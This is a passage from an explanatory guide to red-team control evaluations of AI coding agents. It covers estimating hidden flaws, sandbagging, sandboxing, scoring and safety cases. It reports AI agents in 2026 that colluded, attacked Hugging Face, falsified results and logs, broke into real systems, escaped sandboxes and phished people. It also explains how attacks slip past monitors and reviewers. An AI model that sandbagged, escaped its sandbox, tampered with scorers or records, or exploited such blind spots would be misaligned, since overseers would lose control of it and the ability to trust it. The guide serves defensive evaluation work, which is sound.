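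The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find and that all testers search at random. In practice some flaws are much easier to find, so the attacker and the defender are more likely to find the same ones, and repairs help more than the calculation suggests. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites research arguing that returns from testing a large system diminish quickly once the most obvious bugs are gone. Early repairs may therefore be well worthwhile, while later ones come closer to Ross Anderson's case.

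He also considers ways to reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the flaws affect security, the attacker needs a hundred helpers, though that is still few compared with the defender's staff. A single repair may remove many flaws at once. Designers can also make the security-critical part small enough for testers to find all its flaws, but he doubted that software companies would do this, because it would make it harder to write programs for their systems. An AI developer may find the last two easier. For example, removing the agent's internet access blocks every attack that depends on it, including those the red team never thought of.

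### Estimating what nobody found

Evaluators can roughly estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams search separately and seeing how much their findings overlap. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose that Team A finds 20 flaws in the billing company's safeguards and Team B finds 15, with 6 flaws on both lists. Team B has found 6 of Team A's 20, or 30%. If Team B was equally good at finding the others, its 15 flaws are 30% of the total, which is therefore 15 ÷ 0.3 = 50. In general:

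estimated total = (Team A's flaws × Team B's flaws) ÷ flaws in common = (20 × 15) ÷ 6 = 50

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws. About 21 remain that neither has seen.

The formula requires the two searches to be independent, meaning that a flaw Team A has found is as likely as any other to be on Team B's list. This is rarely quite true. Two teams with the same training will look in the same places, and even teams with nothing in common will both tend to find the easy flaws. Their lists then overlap too much, and the estimate comes out too low. If the teams had 10 flaws in common instead of 6, the formula would give a total of 30, of which they had found 25. The company would believe that 5 flaws remained when there might be 25 left.

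The opposite error occurs if the teams divide the work. If one examines the build machines and the other the test database, they may find almost none of the same flaws, and the formula will then give a total that is far too high. The estimate is also unreliable when the numbers are small. With 5 flaws in common it is 60, and with 7 it is about 43.

Software companies can use their own engineers and outside researchers as the two teams. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* explains that estimating how many bugs remain helps a company judge the quality of its engineering, because it can compare that number with the bugs it has found. Both teams must have searched the same software, which is difficult when engineers keep changing it. Microsoft suggests counting only bugs in code shared by the released version and the version in development. In a control evaluation, the blue team can leave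 the safeguards unchanged until both teams have finished searching.

The teams also mustn't compare notes before then. This conflicts with the aim of making the red team as strong as possible, since people usually attack better when they share ideas. Evaluators can meet both requirements by keeping the teams apart while they search, calculating the estimate, and then combining the teams for the attacks that count.

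Microsoft also warns that nobody can count all unknown bugs, because some belong to classes that nobody has discovered yet. This is the most serious limitation for control evaluators. Two human teams might find nearly the same flaws and conclude that few remained, while missing a whole class that only a model would notice. The estimate is best read as a minimum, so a low figure is a poor reason to stop searching.

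### When the model is the better attacker

CeSIA accepts that control evaluations fail if a model can devise attacks that people can't understand even after long analysis. The evaluations become less reliable well before that point, because every gain in the model's skill offsets some of the red team's advantage in time and information.

AI agents can already break into real companies, as OpenAI's agents showed at Hugging Face in July 2026, but that doesn't prove they are better than professional penetration testers. To find out, evaluators could give both the same copy of a network, the same permissions and the same amount of time. They should count only flaws that someone else has confirmed, since an agent that reports hundreds of suspected flaws will be right about some by chance. They should also compare which flaws each side found. If the agent finds fewer flaws than the professionals,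 but the professionals missed half of the ones it found, a human red team is a poor stand-in for it.

The billing company's agent already has its account and permissions, so the important skill there is getting a hidden weakness past a reviewer who knows the software. A model that is mediocre at breaking into networks could be very good at this, because it writes and explains code all day. Comparing hacking skill therefore wouldn't show whether the red team can stand in for the model. Evaluators should instead compare the two on the attacks in the threat model, using harmless markers.

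A model can also be a better attacker than the red team without being cleverer. If it could check one of Weissman's hypotheses in ten minutes, forty copies could check 480 in two hours, which would take his team of four at least six months. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, said that how to simulate a realistic AI attacker was an open question.

### When the model plays its own adversary

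The obvious solution is to have the model itself play the red team. Its skill and blind spots would then match the adversary's exactly. Evaluators could run many copies, give them the full description of the safeguards, and ask for the best attacks they can devise.

Using the model itself as the red team works only if it tries its best. A scheming model has a reason to sandbag, or underperform deliberately. If its best attacks would succeed 20% of the time, it could submit attacks that succeed 3% of the time. Nothing in the result would show that the model had held back, so the company would conclude that its safeguards were good and leave them unchanged.

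Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's ordinary work. If the model routinely finds subtle bugs in other people's code but can't think of one when asked to plant it, the contrast is suspicious, because the two tasks need much the same knowledge. It is weak evidence, however, since many models are also trained to refuse harmful requests, and a model may do badly at attacks for that reason alone.

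A stronger method is to train the model to attack. The evaluators let it make many attempts and adjust it after each one so that it becomes more likely to repeat whatever worked. A model that sometimes attacks well will then do so more often, even if it has been hiding the ability. But if it never makes a good attempt, the training has nothing to reinforce, so the evaluators may also have to train it on good attacks written by people or other models. Researchers have often recovered skills this way from models they had taught to hide them. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew which skill to look for and could tell when they had recovered all of it.

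Control evaluators don't know how good the model's best attack is, so they can't tell when to stop training it to attack. If the training examples come from people, a sandbagging model could rise to the level of those people and stay there. CeSIA also points out that this training produces a model that is good at attacking and at hiding its intentions, so the evaluators have to keep it isolated.

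Evaluators can compare the model's attacks with those of models from other developers, or of older models that seem too weak to scheme successfully. These models are less likely to share the tested model's goals, but they may also be less skilled. If a weaker model attacks much more successfully than the one under test, either the stronger model is holding back or the evaluators are using it incorrectly. They should find out which before they accept the result.

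### Making up for a weak red team

If the evaluators suspect that the model is more skilled than their red team, they can tell the red team things that no model could know, such as the exact score the monitoring program gives to each draft of a change. A red team that can see the score doesn't have to guess what looks suspicious, which makes up for some missing skill. The evaluators can also use a program to search through far more variations of an attack than people could try.

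Extra information helps less when nobody on the red team can imagine the right kind of attack. Someone who has never thought of hiding a weakness in a generated file won't get the idea from seeing the score of an ordinary change.

The evaluators can also handicap the blue team. They might halve the reviewer's time or replace the monitoring program with an older version, and still require the safeguards to hold. Engineers similarly design a bridge for more than the heaviest traffic it will carry. But the size of the handicap is hard to choose because nobody knows how much better the model is than the red team, whereas engineers know how much lorries weigh.

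Past tests can help evaluators decide how much to cut the reviewer's time. Suppose last year's attacks got past the safeguards 5% of the time, while attacks written with this year's model get past the same safeguards 15% of the time. The evaluators can work out what cut in the reviewer's time would have raised the success rate of last year's attacks to 15%, then make the same cut in this year's test to allow for another year of progress. This method assumes that progress will continue at the same rate, and it fails if future attacks are so good that the reviewer wouldn't recognise them however long she had.

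A more modest remedy is for the company to claim only that the safeguards are adequate for models that score below a stated level on tests of the relevant skills. For example, it could use practice tasks in which the red team and the model each try to get a harmless marker past an experienced reviewer. If the red team succeeds in 40% of the tasks and the current model in 25%, the company can rely on the red team's result for now. If the supplier then delivers a model that succeeds in 45%, the company can no longer rely on that result and needs a better red team.

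This seems the most defensible of the remedies because it doesn't require the red team to be better than every future model. It also gives the company a reason to choose a less capable model when one can do the job, which is roughly what CeSIA recommends to developers. But a sandbagging model would score 25% however skilled it was, so the company should measure the model after training it on the tasks, leave a wide margin, and use the other remedies too.

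### A red team with too much help

All these remedies raise the red team's success rate, and they can raise it above what a deployed agent could achieve. For example, a red team with unlimited access to the monitoring program might find that an odd arrangement of blank lines makes the program overlook a harmful change. No one could have predicted this from the program's design, so a deployed agent that never sees the program's scores would have almost no chance of finding it. The test would still record that the safeguard had failed.

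The stand-in assumption still holds in such a case, but the error could lead the company to spend money on fixing the wrong thing. It might pay for a second monitoring program to catch odd arrangements of blank lines, while the agent's real opportunity lay in the files that reviewers don't read. It might also abandon a useful safeguard because the red team had made it look worthless. If the red team succeeds nearly every time, whatever the blue team does, the evaluators can't tell which safeguards are better.

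One way to avoid this is to train two monitoring programs the same way but on different examples. The red team practises against one, with as much feedback as it likes, and the evaluators then measure its attacks against the other. Attacks that depend on a quirk of the first program will usually fail against the second, so those that still work will mostly exploit a weakness in the general approach, which a capable model might have found by reasoning.

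During the final measurement, the red team should get the feedback that the deployed model would get. At the billing company, the agent learns whether the reviewer approved its change and may read her comments. It might also see comments on changes made by the other thirty-nine copies. If the company later stopped showing agents one another's rejected changes, the evaluators could withhold that information from the red team too and measure how much safer the company had become.

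## Keeping the test from doing harm

A red team that can attack as well as the model may also do as much damage. Security testers limit the damage by agreeing with the client on rules of engagement, which cover what the testers may do, whose systems they may test, and whom they must call if something goes wrong. Human testers can read these rules and have good reasons to obey them. In 2026, however, several AI models went beyond the limits of their tests and broke into the computers of uninvolved organisations. Evaluators therefore have to build the limits into the test environment as well.

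### Rules of engagement

Breaking into someone else's computer without permission is a crime in most countries, so the owner gives a penetration tester written permission before the work starts.

The rules then set out how the testers will work. The ECB expects a bank's red team to list the techniques it may and may not use, and to plan separate precautions for each scenario. The white team can point out dates when an attack would disrupt important work, such as preparing the quarterly accounts.

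Before the test, the red team also gives the white team and the test manager a list of the internet domains, email addresses and other infrastructure that it knows it will use. If the bank's security staff later find an intruder, the white team can check the intruder's infrastructure against the list. Without the list, the white team might mistake a real criminal for a tester and let the attack continue.

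The ECB requires status meetings at least once a week and prefers them daily. The red team may also need to contact the white team urgently, for instance before taking a flag. Both sides keep their messages so they can prove who approved what. The red team logs everything it does, which helps the bank trace any damage and replay the attack afterwards.

Someone must also be able to stop the test at any hour, as the agency's observer did in Weissman's story about the runaway printing loop. The red team has to protect its own machines during the test, because anyone who broke into them could steal the sensitive data it had collected from the bank. It deletes that data from its machines after the final reports.

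### The courthouse in Iowa

Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, penetration testers from the security company Coalfire, entered the Dallas County courthouse in Adel, Iowa. The state's court administration had hired Coalfire to test the security of its buildings. An alarm went off and sheriff's deputies arrived. The testers showed the deputies a letter of authorisation, and the deputies phoned an official named in it, who confirmed the job.

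Then the sheriff arrived and arrested both men anyway. The courthouse belonged to the county, and he didn't accept that the state could authorise anyone to break into it. The testers spent most of a day in jail on burglary charges, which prosecutors later reduced to trespassing and dropped in January 2020. The court administration said it had not expected the testers to force their way into a building, while Coalfire believed the contract allowed it. In January 2026 the county agreed to pay the two men $600,000 to settle their lawsuit.

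The testers had written permission, but the state and the county disagreed about who could give it, and the state and Coalfire disagreed about what it covered. An AI developer could make the same mistakes. It can authorise an attack on its own machines, but not on the public repository from which its agent downloads software, or on a stranger's website.

### Why a model needs more than written rules

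The two testers thought they were within the rules, and when the deputies questioned them, they stopped and explained themselves. Ignoring the rules could have ended their careers, a deterrent that doesn't apply to a model. Evaluators can't be sure that a model will understand the rules or follow them, and in a control evaluation they assume it will try to break them.

Even a well-intentioned model may find a way around a rule. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, which often bypass restrictions nobody thought to write down. Each rule therefore needs a technical control to back it up. Evaluators put the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach.

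| Rule | With human testers | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The owner of every system in scope agrees in writing | The owners still agree, and the model has no connection to anyone else's systems |
| Forbidden techniques | The testers promise not to use them | The evaluators remove the means, for example by supplying only fake passwords |
| Advance notice | The testers list the infrastructure they will use | The evaluators list every connection the test needs and treat any other as an emergency |
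| Logs | The testers record their own actions | A separate machine records them, and the model can't change the record |
| Stopping | Someone phones the red team | A switch disconnects every copy at once, automatically if one crosses the boundary |
| Clean-up | The testers delete the client's data | The evaluators wipe the machines, cancel all passwords and look for anything the model left elsewhere |

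The test has to have an automatic stop because a model can do a lot before someone notices an alert and picks up the phone. Clean-up also has to cover the records of the test. A later model trained on those records could learn how the safeguards work and which attacks got past them.

### Models that left their tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a difficult test of hacking skill and meant each to work alone. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, breaking into the production systems the company uses to serve its customers and obtaining data.

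SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* (2026) recounts that the news prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and traced the three incidents to six of them. All six ran in environments supplied by Irregular, a company that tests AI models.

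In the first incident, the evaluators asked Claude Opus 4.7 to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Claude couldn't reach the fictional target, so it found the real site and broke into it. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, according to the news site BTW Media. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The third involved an internal research model.

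Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A developer that runs a few hundred tests would probably never see such an incident, but one that runs hundreds of thousands should expect several. The security company Sophos points out that the earliest of the three breaches happened in April, and Anthropic found it months later by reading its transcripts. Anthropic used the logs to identify and contact the victims, but an alarm at the boundary might have stopped the attack while it was happening.

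Google and Meta have also reported agents going rogue, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes a case that the UK's AI Security Institute published on 28 July. In it, an agent created two fake identities, tried to trick people with targeted phishing messages, and rewrote the project's record of changes when someone challenged it.

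Permission for one act can also lead to another that nobody approved. In an internal test that it reported in April, Anthropic told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sandbox. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model succeeded, sent a message to a researcher and published details online of what it had done. The evaluators had not asked it to publish anything. A human tester who published a client's weaknesses without asking would probably lose that client.

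In most of the cases that the Coalition for Secure AI reviewed, the agents used internet access that someone had given them, on purpose or through a configuration error, rather than breaking out of a sandbox. Checking the network settings carefully before each test would prevent many such incidents. It would help less against agents that break out by finding a flaw nobody knew about, as OpenAI's did. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

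### Why tests of hacking skill are relevant

Most of these incidents happened in tests of how well a model can hack, not in control evaluations. They still matter to control evaluators, because the safeguard being tested can't be relied on to contain the test. A competent red team will sometimes get past it, and a separate barrier then has to keep the red team from reaching the outside world.

Evaluators also tend to switch off a model's usual protections to see what it can do. Anthropic said its usual protections would have blocked what Claude did in the three incidents. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in the setup it uses for ChatGPT. That is reassuring for ordinary users, but it also means that a model can be far more dangerous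 during a test than in normal use, especially if the evaluators have trained it to attack.

Some control evaluations carry much less risk. If people play the red team, the usual rules of engagement may be enough. If a model only proposes changes to a program, and nobody runs them, it has few ways to hurt anyone. Evaluators should base the precautions on what the model can do during the test, regardless of what they call the test.

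### What the agents were after

Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and why the agents had joined it. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes their judgement that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents' work. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many agents wanted to trick or tamper with this program, while others were looking for solutions to their tasks, or for passwords and shared infrastructure.

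The test itself is also a target, and a threat model can easily leave it out. The billing company's evaluators listed only what the company must not lose. An agent trying to get a high score may gain more from attacking the white team's server, where the arrival of a dummy bill counts as a captured flag. The evaluators should protect the scoring program, the answers and the logs as carefully as the company's own assets. They should also consider who else holds information about the test. In OpenAI's test, the agents attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in running the test.

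The agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done. According to Greenblatt, they changed some logs but not the originals that the investigators' transcripts came from. More than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false results that agents had deliberately produced, although the false results the investigators saw were easy to spot. If the agents had been able to reach the original records, the investigators would have found it much harder to work out what happened.

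Each agent had its own sandbox, but the sandboxes didn't isolate them because they could all write to a shared internal service. Evaluators who run many copies should look for every place where one copy can leave information for another, and check that the barriers between them work. They also can't assume that each copy will protect its own score, because some agents deliberately ended their runs to learn how the scorer worked and tell the others. A copy willing to get caught to help the others is harder to deter than one that acts alone.

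None of this shows that the agents were scheming in the sense a control evaluation assumes. Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and most seem to have been pursuing the score OpenAI had asked them to pursue. The investigators judged motives from the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete. Almost all of the investigators' data also came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. But a model can do harm during a test without scheming, and a scheming model could use the same opportunities.

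### A sandbox inside a sandbox

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's Siren test, which lets a model leave its sandbox without reaching anything real. The researchers built 26 sandboxes and deliberately left a weakness in each. They gave the model a routine task and put something useful outside the sandbox, such as a password or a file. The model could not finish some of the tasks without leaving. Some instructions stressed urgency or told the model to look everywhere, but none gave it permission to leave.

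A model that escapes the first sandbox is still inside a second, which has no connection to the outside world. The second sandbox has to be secure because the researchers have deliberately weakened the first. It should also work differently from the first. If each barrier fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both will fail about once in 10,000 attempts. But if both run on the same software, one flaw may open both, and the second adds very little protection.

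Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports results for six Claude models tested in more than 1,700 scenarios without the protections that Anthropic adds to its products. The four most recent models looked outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32% of scenarios, but misused what they found in only 0.6 to 1.6%. The rates of misuse for the older Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 were 12.7% and 25.8%.

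The researchers also added six rules and a description of the sandbox to the models' instructions. One rule was to stop and tell someone if a task required access the model didn't have. The models then left the sandbox 68 to 96% less often, so written rules are worth having. But Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter of scenarios, and a scheming model could ignore the rules whenever it expected to get away with it.

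Two other measures helped. One was a pair of tools that let the model report a weakness in the sandbox and see whether another model had already reported it. The other was a program that checks each command before it runs. When the researchers replayed the cases of misuse, this program blocked the first command aimed at the bait 96 to 100% of the time. But they had adjusted it using the same cases, so it may do worse on new ones. With all three measures, misuse fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. However, two of the models' completion rates fell by about nine percentage points on tasks they could have done without leaving the sandbox.

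Siren tests inclination, because the model itself decides whether to leave, but control evaluators can still copy its design. At the billing company, they could connect the agent to a copy of the build machines, a stored set of software libraries and imitations of the hospitals' servers. If the red team got a marker into a release, the release would go to the imitation servers. If the red team escaped from the copy, it would reach an empty network, and an alarm would disconnect it.

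### When the model recognises the simulation

The more thoroughly evaluators isolate a test, the less it resembles ordinary work, and the model may notice. UK AISI put an agent in a sandbox with almost no access to outside networks and asked it to learn as much as it could about its situation. The agent identified the institute by name, worked out the full name of the person running it and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. Most models under test aren't told to investigate, but a scheming model would have a reason to.

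In Siren, the four recent models raised the possibility of a test in 43 to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The recent models also behaved better, but the researchers don't know how much of the improvement came from training and how much from suspicion. O'Rahilly thinks suspicion may instead make models behave worse. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) quotes a WIRED article in which he says that, in other experiments, Claude seemed to behave more responsibly when it thought a scenario was real.

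The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July fit his view to some extent. Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package believing it was in a simulation. In the case of the real website, according to BTW Media, the model noticed evidence that the target was real but sometimes reasoned that the company must still be part of the exercise. A model used to simulations may treat a real system as part of the exercise, which makes a test that doesn't fully isolate the model especially dangerous.

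Control evaluations are less affected than tests of inclination when the model recognises the simulation, because the red team already knows it is in a test and its job is to attack. A model playing the red team may still sandbag, but making the simulation more realistic won't help much if the evaluators have told the model about the test. Realism matters more for the defenders and for the routes an attack can take. A reviewer who knows the releases are fake may read less carefully, and a copy of the company's network may lack the forgotten connection that a real attacker would use.

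The evaluators can get some of this realism back by running the harmless parts of the test on the real network. At the billing company, the marker is harmless, so the white team can put a change containing it into the reviewer's ordinary queue and quietly remove it before the release. The reviewer works as she normally would, and the hospitals never receive the marker. Attempts to gain new permissions or reach the internet are more dangerous and should stay in the sealed copy. Someone has to keep that copy up to date, because any difference between it and the real network could keep the red team from finding a route.

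## Scoring the test and stating what it shows

When the red team stops, the evaluators have a record of what it tried and how the defenders responded. They have to turn this record into a few numbers, and the numbers into a claim that managers can rely on. Even a well-run test can produce a misleading number, and people often draw conclusions that a good number doesn't support.

### Four measures from security testing

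The simplest measure is the number of flags the red team captured. Security testers also record the time to detection and the time to containment, both measured from the red team's first action. Detection is when a defender recognises an attack, and containment is when the red team can do no more damage. Testers also count false alarms, because a monitor could catch every attack by raising an alarm on every action.

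An alert should count as a detection only if someone understands it. The government services organisation that CISA tested received plenty of alerts, but its staff never realised that anyone had broken in, so it had no detection time. An average detection time leaves out missed attacks like this one, so evaluators should report the share of attacks detected next to the average. If defenders notice four attacks out of ten, each after about five minutes, the average is about five minutes even though they missed six attacks.

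False alarms are also easy to misreport. Suppose a monitoring program flags 90% of harmful changes and 2% of harmless ones. In a test where one change in ten is harmful, about 83% of its alarms are real. In ordinary work, where perhaps one change in 10,000 is harmful, about one alarm in 220 is real. Evaluators should report the 2% false alarm rate, which doesn't depend on how many attacks they put into the test.

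### Harm that nobody can undo

Average times are a good guide when damage grows slowly and staff can repair it, but a poor one when the damage happens at one moment and nobody can reverse it. Suppose an agent needs five minutes to copy patients' bills to an outside server, and a company is choosing between two sets of safeguards. The first set contains nine attacks out of ten after 1 minute and the tenth after 21 minutes, for an average of 3 minutes. The second contains every attack after 4 minutes. The first set has the better average but lets one attack in ten succeed, while the second stops them all.

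For such harms, the evaluators should work out how long the defenders have and report how often they finished in time. The billing company's four flags from the threat model need different treatment:

| Outcome | Can the company undo it? | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden weakness reaches the hospitals | Only partly, once they have installed it | Share of attempts stopped before the release |
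| Copies of patients' bills leave the company | No | Share of attempts stopped before the first copy leaves |
| The agent gains access that nobody approved | Usually, by withdrawing it | Time to containment, and what the agent did in the meantime |
| Staff can't send out an urgent repair | They can restore the service, but not the lost time | Length of the delay |

A company with two weeks between releases has time to spend three days finding a hidden weakness, but three days would be far too long for the bills.

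### What 300 failed attempts show

If a red team fails in all 300 of its attempts, its true success rate could still be above zero. To see how far above, assume that the rate is 1%. Each attempt then fails with probability 0.99, and the chance that all 300 fail is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

If all 300 attempts fail, the success rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 1% or more would produce 300 failures in a row less than 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, *n* failures and no successes give a 95% upper bound of 3 ÷ *n* on the success rate.

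A few successes raise the upper bound quickly. If the red team succeeds 3 times in 300, its measured rate is 1%, but the upper bound is about 2.6%. The company should plan around the upper bound, since the red team may have been unlucky.

To show that fewer than one in 10,000 attacks succeed, the red team would have to fail about 30,000 times. A reviewer who reads 20 changes a day would need 1,500 working days to review that many attacks, even if she read nothing else. A test that includes human reviewers can therefore support only fairly modest claims about how rarely attacks succeed.

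The attempts also have to be independent. A red team might write 300 harmful changes by making 30 small variations on each of 10 ideas. If the variations on an idea all succeed or fail together, the test contains only 10 independent attempts, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%. Evaluators should report the number of different ideas as well as the number of attempts.

### Attacks that take several steps

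Some attacks need many steps, and each step gives the defenders another chance to notice. If an attack has ten necessary steps, and the defenders have an independent 20% chance of catching each one, the whole attack goes unnoticed with probability

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%

If an attack needs only one step, it goes unnoticed 80% of the time. Defenders therefore do much better against an intruder who has to break in, explore the network and take over accounts than against an insider who already has what he needs. The billing company's agent is closer to the insider, because it only has to get one change past a monitoring program and a reviewer.

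The 11% figure also assumes that the defenders' chances of catching each step are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose the monitoring program catches 40% of the steps in one half of all ten-step attacks and none in the other half, because it doesn't recognise that kind of attack. Its average is still 20% per step, but about 50% of attacks finish unnoticed: almost none of the first half and all of the second. An adversary that knew which kind of attack the program didn't recognise would succeed every time.

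When it is impractical to run every long attack from start to finish, evaluators can estimate the overall success rate by measuring each step separately and multiplying the steps' success rates. They should still run at least some complete attacks to check the estimate.

### An adversary chooses its attempt

A more serious weakness of the calculation for the 300 attempts is that its success rate applies only to attempts like those in the test, and a model trying to succeed will look for other kinds.

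Suppose the red team receives 300 of the billing company's ordinary tasks, picked at random, and tries to hide a weakness in each. The reviewer catches every attack except those in automatically generated files, which she never reads. One task in 200 involves such a file. The chance that the red team's sample contains no such task is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. In that case all 300 attacks fail, and the evaluators report a success rate below 1%.

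The report is correct for a task picked at random, since the true rate is 0.5%. But the agent can work honestly until it gets a task with a generated file, then attack and be certain to succeed. If each of the company's 1,000 daily changes is a separate task, its agents get about five such chances a day.

The red team can reduce this problem by searching for the best attack and then repeating it enough times to measure it. If the red team had found the generated files, it would have needed only a few attempts to show that the safeguard failed. The resulting bound applies to the best attack the red team found, and it covers the model's best attack only if the stand-in assumption holds.

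### The Air Force's study of Multics

The difference between random failure and deliberate attack also mattered in one of the best-known early penetration studies. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted a single computer in the Pentagon to serve people with different levels of clearance, and it was considering Multics. Honeywell, the manufacturer, thought Multics was already secure enough and at first declined an Air Force proposal to improve its security. The Air Force had two of its officers attack the system to find out whether it was secure.

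In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Paul Karger and Roger Schell reprinted their 1974 report on these attacks and looked back on it. Schell was the major who had commissioned Anderson's study. He and Karger had less than half of one person's working time for the project, so they aimed to find only one flaw in each of three areas: the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They rehearsed each attack on a Multics machine in Rome, New York, before trying it on another at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

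A program tested the hardware by trying to violate a security rule about once a minute. It ran for 1,100 hours over a year and made nearly 70,000 attempts, without finding any component that had failed. By the rule of thumb above, the failure rate was below about one in 23,000 attempts. That conclusion is fair for worn or faulty parts, because their failures aren't timed to avoid the test.

While experimenting with the same program, however, they noticed an unusual sequence of instructions that made the hardware skip its access checks. It was a design error, so anyone who knew the sequence could exploit it at any time. According to Honeywell, engineers had introduced the error when they modified the machine at MIT, then made the same modification everywhere else.

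They found three software flaws instead of the one they wanted. Two of these also went back to changes in the system:

- To save time, the designers had let a powerful routine run outside the protected core of the operating system. Someone proposed a special review of such routines, but nobody carried it out. The routine trusted a value that any user could alter, and an attacker could use it to take control.
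- The designers had also unlocked a register, a small store inside the processor, to make life easier for people writing programming languages. Code in the protected core depended on the lock. Staff began looking for all the places that did, and never finished. Karger and Schell guessed that they had missed some, and were right.

The defenders did badly at detection. The officers' first attempt at one attack, in June 1972, crashed the system, and the maintenance staff blamed a disk error. When the officers moved another attack to MIT that October, mistakes in their code caused two more crashes. They also altered the dates meant to show when files had been changed. Because they had rehearsed elsewhere, a monitoring system at MIT would have had little more than one odd event to detect, however many steps the preparation had taken.

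### The trap door that Honeywell delivered

Karger and Schell also tested whether an attacker could get hidden code to a customer. They planted a trap door in the version of Multics that programmers at MIT were developing for a newer machine. They made it harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Honeywell then delivered the trap door to the Pentagon as part of the ordinary software. The published report contained a hint about it, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

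The billing company's flag for its released software, getting a harmless marker to customers without raising the alarm, is almost the same experiment. A single success was enough to show, without any statistics, that the manufacturer's checks could miss a trap door.

### Why they wanted to rebuild the system

Karger and Schell thought the basic design of Multics was sound and much better than that of other systems of the time. They blamed the flaws on careless implementation. Patching would not help much, because a patch usually removes one way of exploiting a mistake and leaves the mistake in place. When MIT independently fixed one of the flaws they had found, the repair blocked that trick but left the general problem unsolved.

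They wanted to rebuild the system around a security kernel, a small core that checks every attempt by a program to use data. The kernel must be tamper-proof, impossible for programs to bypass, and small enough for people to prove correct. The last condition matters most, because a proof covers attacks that no tester has imagined. Existing operating systems were far too large to prove correct.

The Air Force stopped work on the Multics kernel in 1976. Multics received other improvements and earned a fairly high government security rating in 1985, but nobody rebuilt it. By 2002, other projects had shown that such kernels were practical, and Karger and Schell complained that the main software companies ignored them. Vendors replied that customers wouldn't pay for the kernels.

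An AI developer can use the same idea for part of its defences. A small program that prevents an agent from approving its own changes may be simple enough to verify. A monitoring program that judges whether a change looks suspicious is too complex to verify, especially if it is an AI model, so the developer can only test it. It therefore makes sense to rely on simple rules as much as possible.

### What a failed attack can support

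The 1974 report repeated Anderson's warning that testers can show that flaws exist but can't prove there are none. In 2002, Karger and Schell added that a team's failure to find flaws "only indicates that the team failed to find any". They considered such tests useless for finding a trap door that opens only to a secret key, since testers who don't know the key will never see it open. But they didn't reject penetration testing altogether, and one of them worked in an IBM laboratory that did it.

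A control evaluation in which no attack succeeds can still provide evidence that a particular adversary probably can't exploit flaws in the safeguards under particular conditions. A developer needs evidence of this kind and doesn't need to prove that its safeguards have no flaws.

Karger and Schell judged Multics unfit for a system open to all kinds of users, but acceptable for one that handled Secret and Top Secret material and restricted who could log in. That judgment depended on the users as well as the software, so it could still have been wrong. Even people with full clearance can be disloyal, as the NSA employees Martin and Mitchell showed when they defected in 1960.

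The billing company could say that a red team used the best attack it had found in 300 independent attempts to get a marker into a release, and failed every time. It could add that the red team had full knowledge of the safeguards and played up to forty copies of the present model with its present permissions. The attack's success rate is therefore below about 1% per attempt, with 95% confidence. A manager who reads this knows what the company tested and can ask about everything else. If the company said only that its safeguards had passed a red-team test, the manager wouldn't know what the test covered.

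### From the result to a safety case

A developer that wants to rely on such a claim can build it into a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a defensible argument. A critic should therefore be able to point to any premise they doubt and ask for the evidence.

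If the billing company wants to argue from its test that the agent is unlikely to get a hidden weakness to the hospitals, it needs five premises:

1. The scope is complete. The threat model includes every route to the harm that the agent could use. If the evaluators left out the build machines, the company needs separate evidence about them.
2. The red team was strong enough. The company should include the practice results that compare the red team with the model, because readers can't judge the red team's skill from its failure to break through.
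3. The test was like deployment. The agent in the test had the same permissions as in daily use, and the reviewer had as much work and as little warning.
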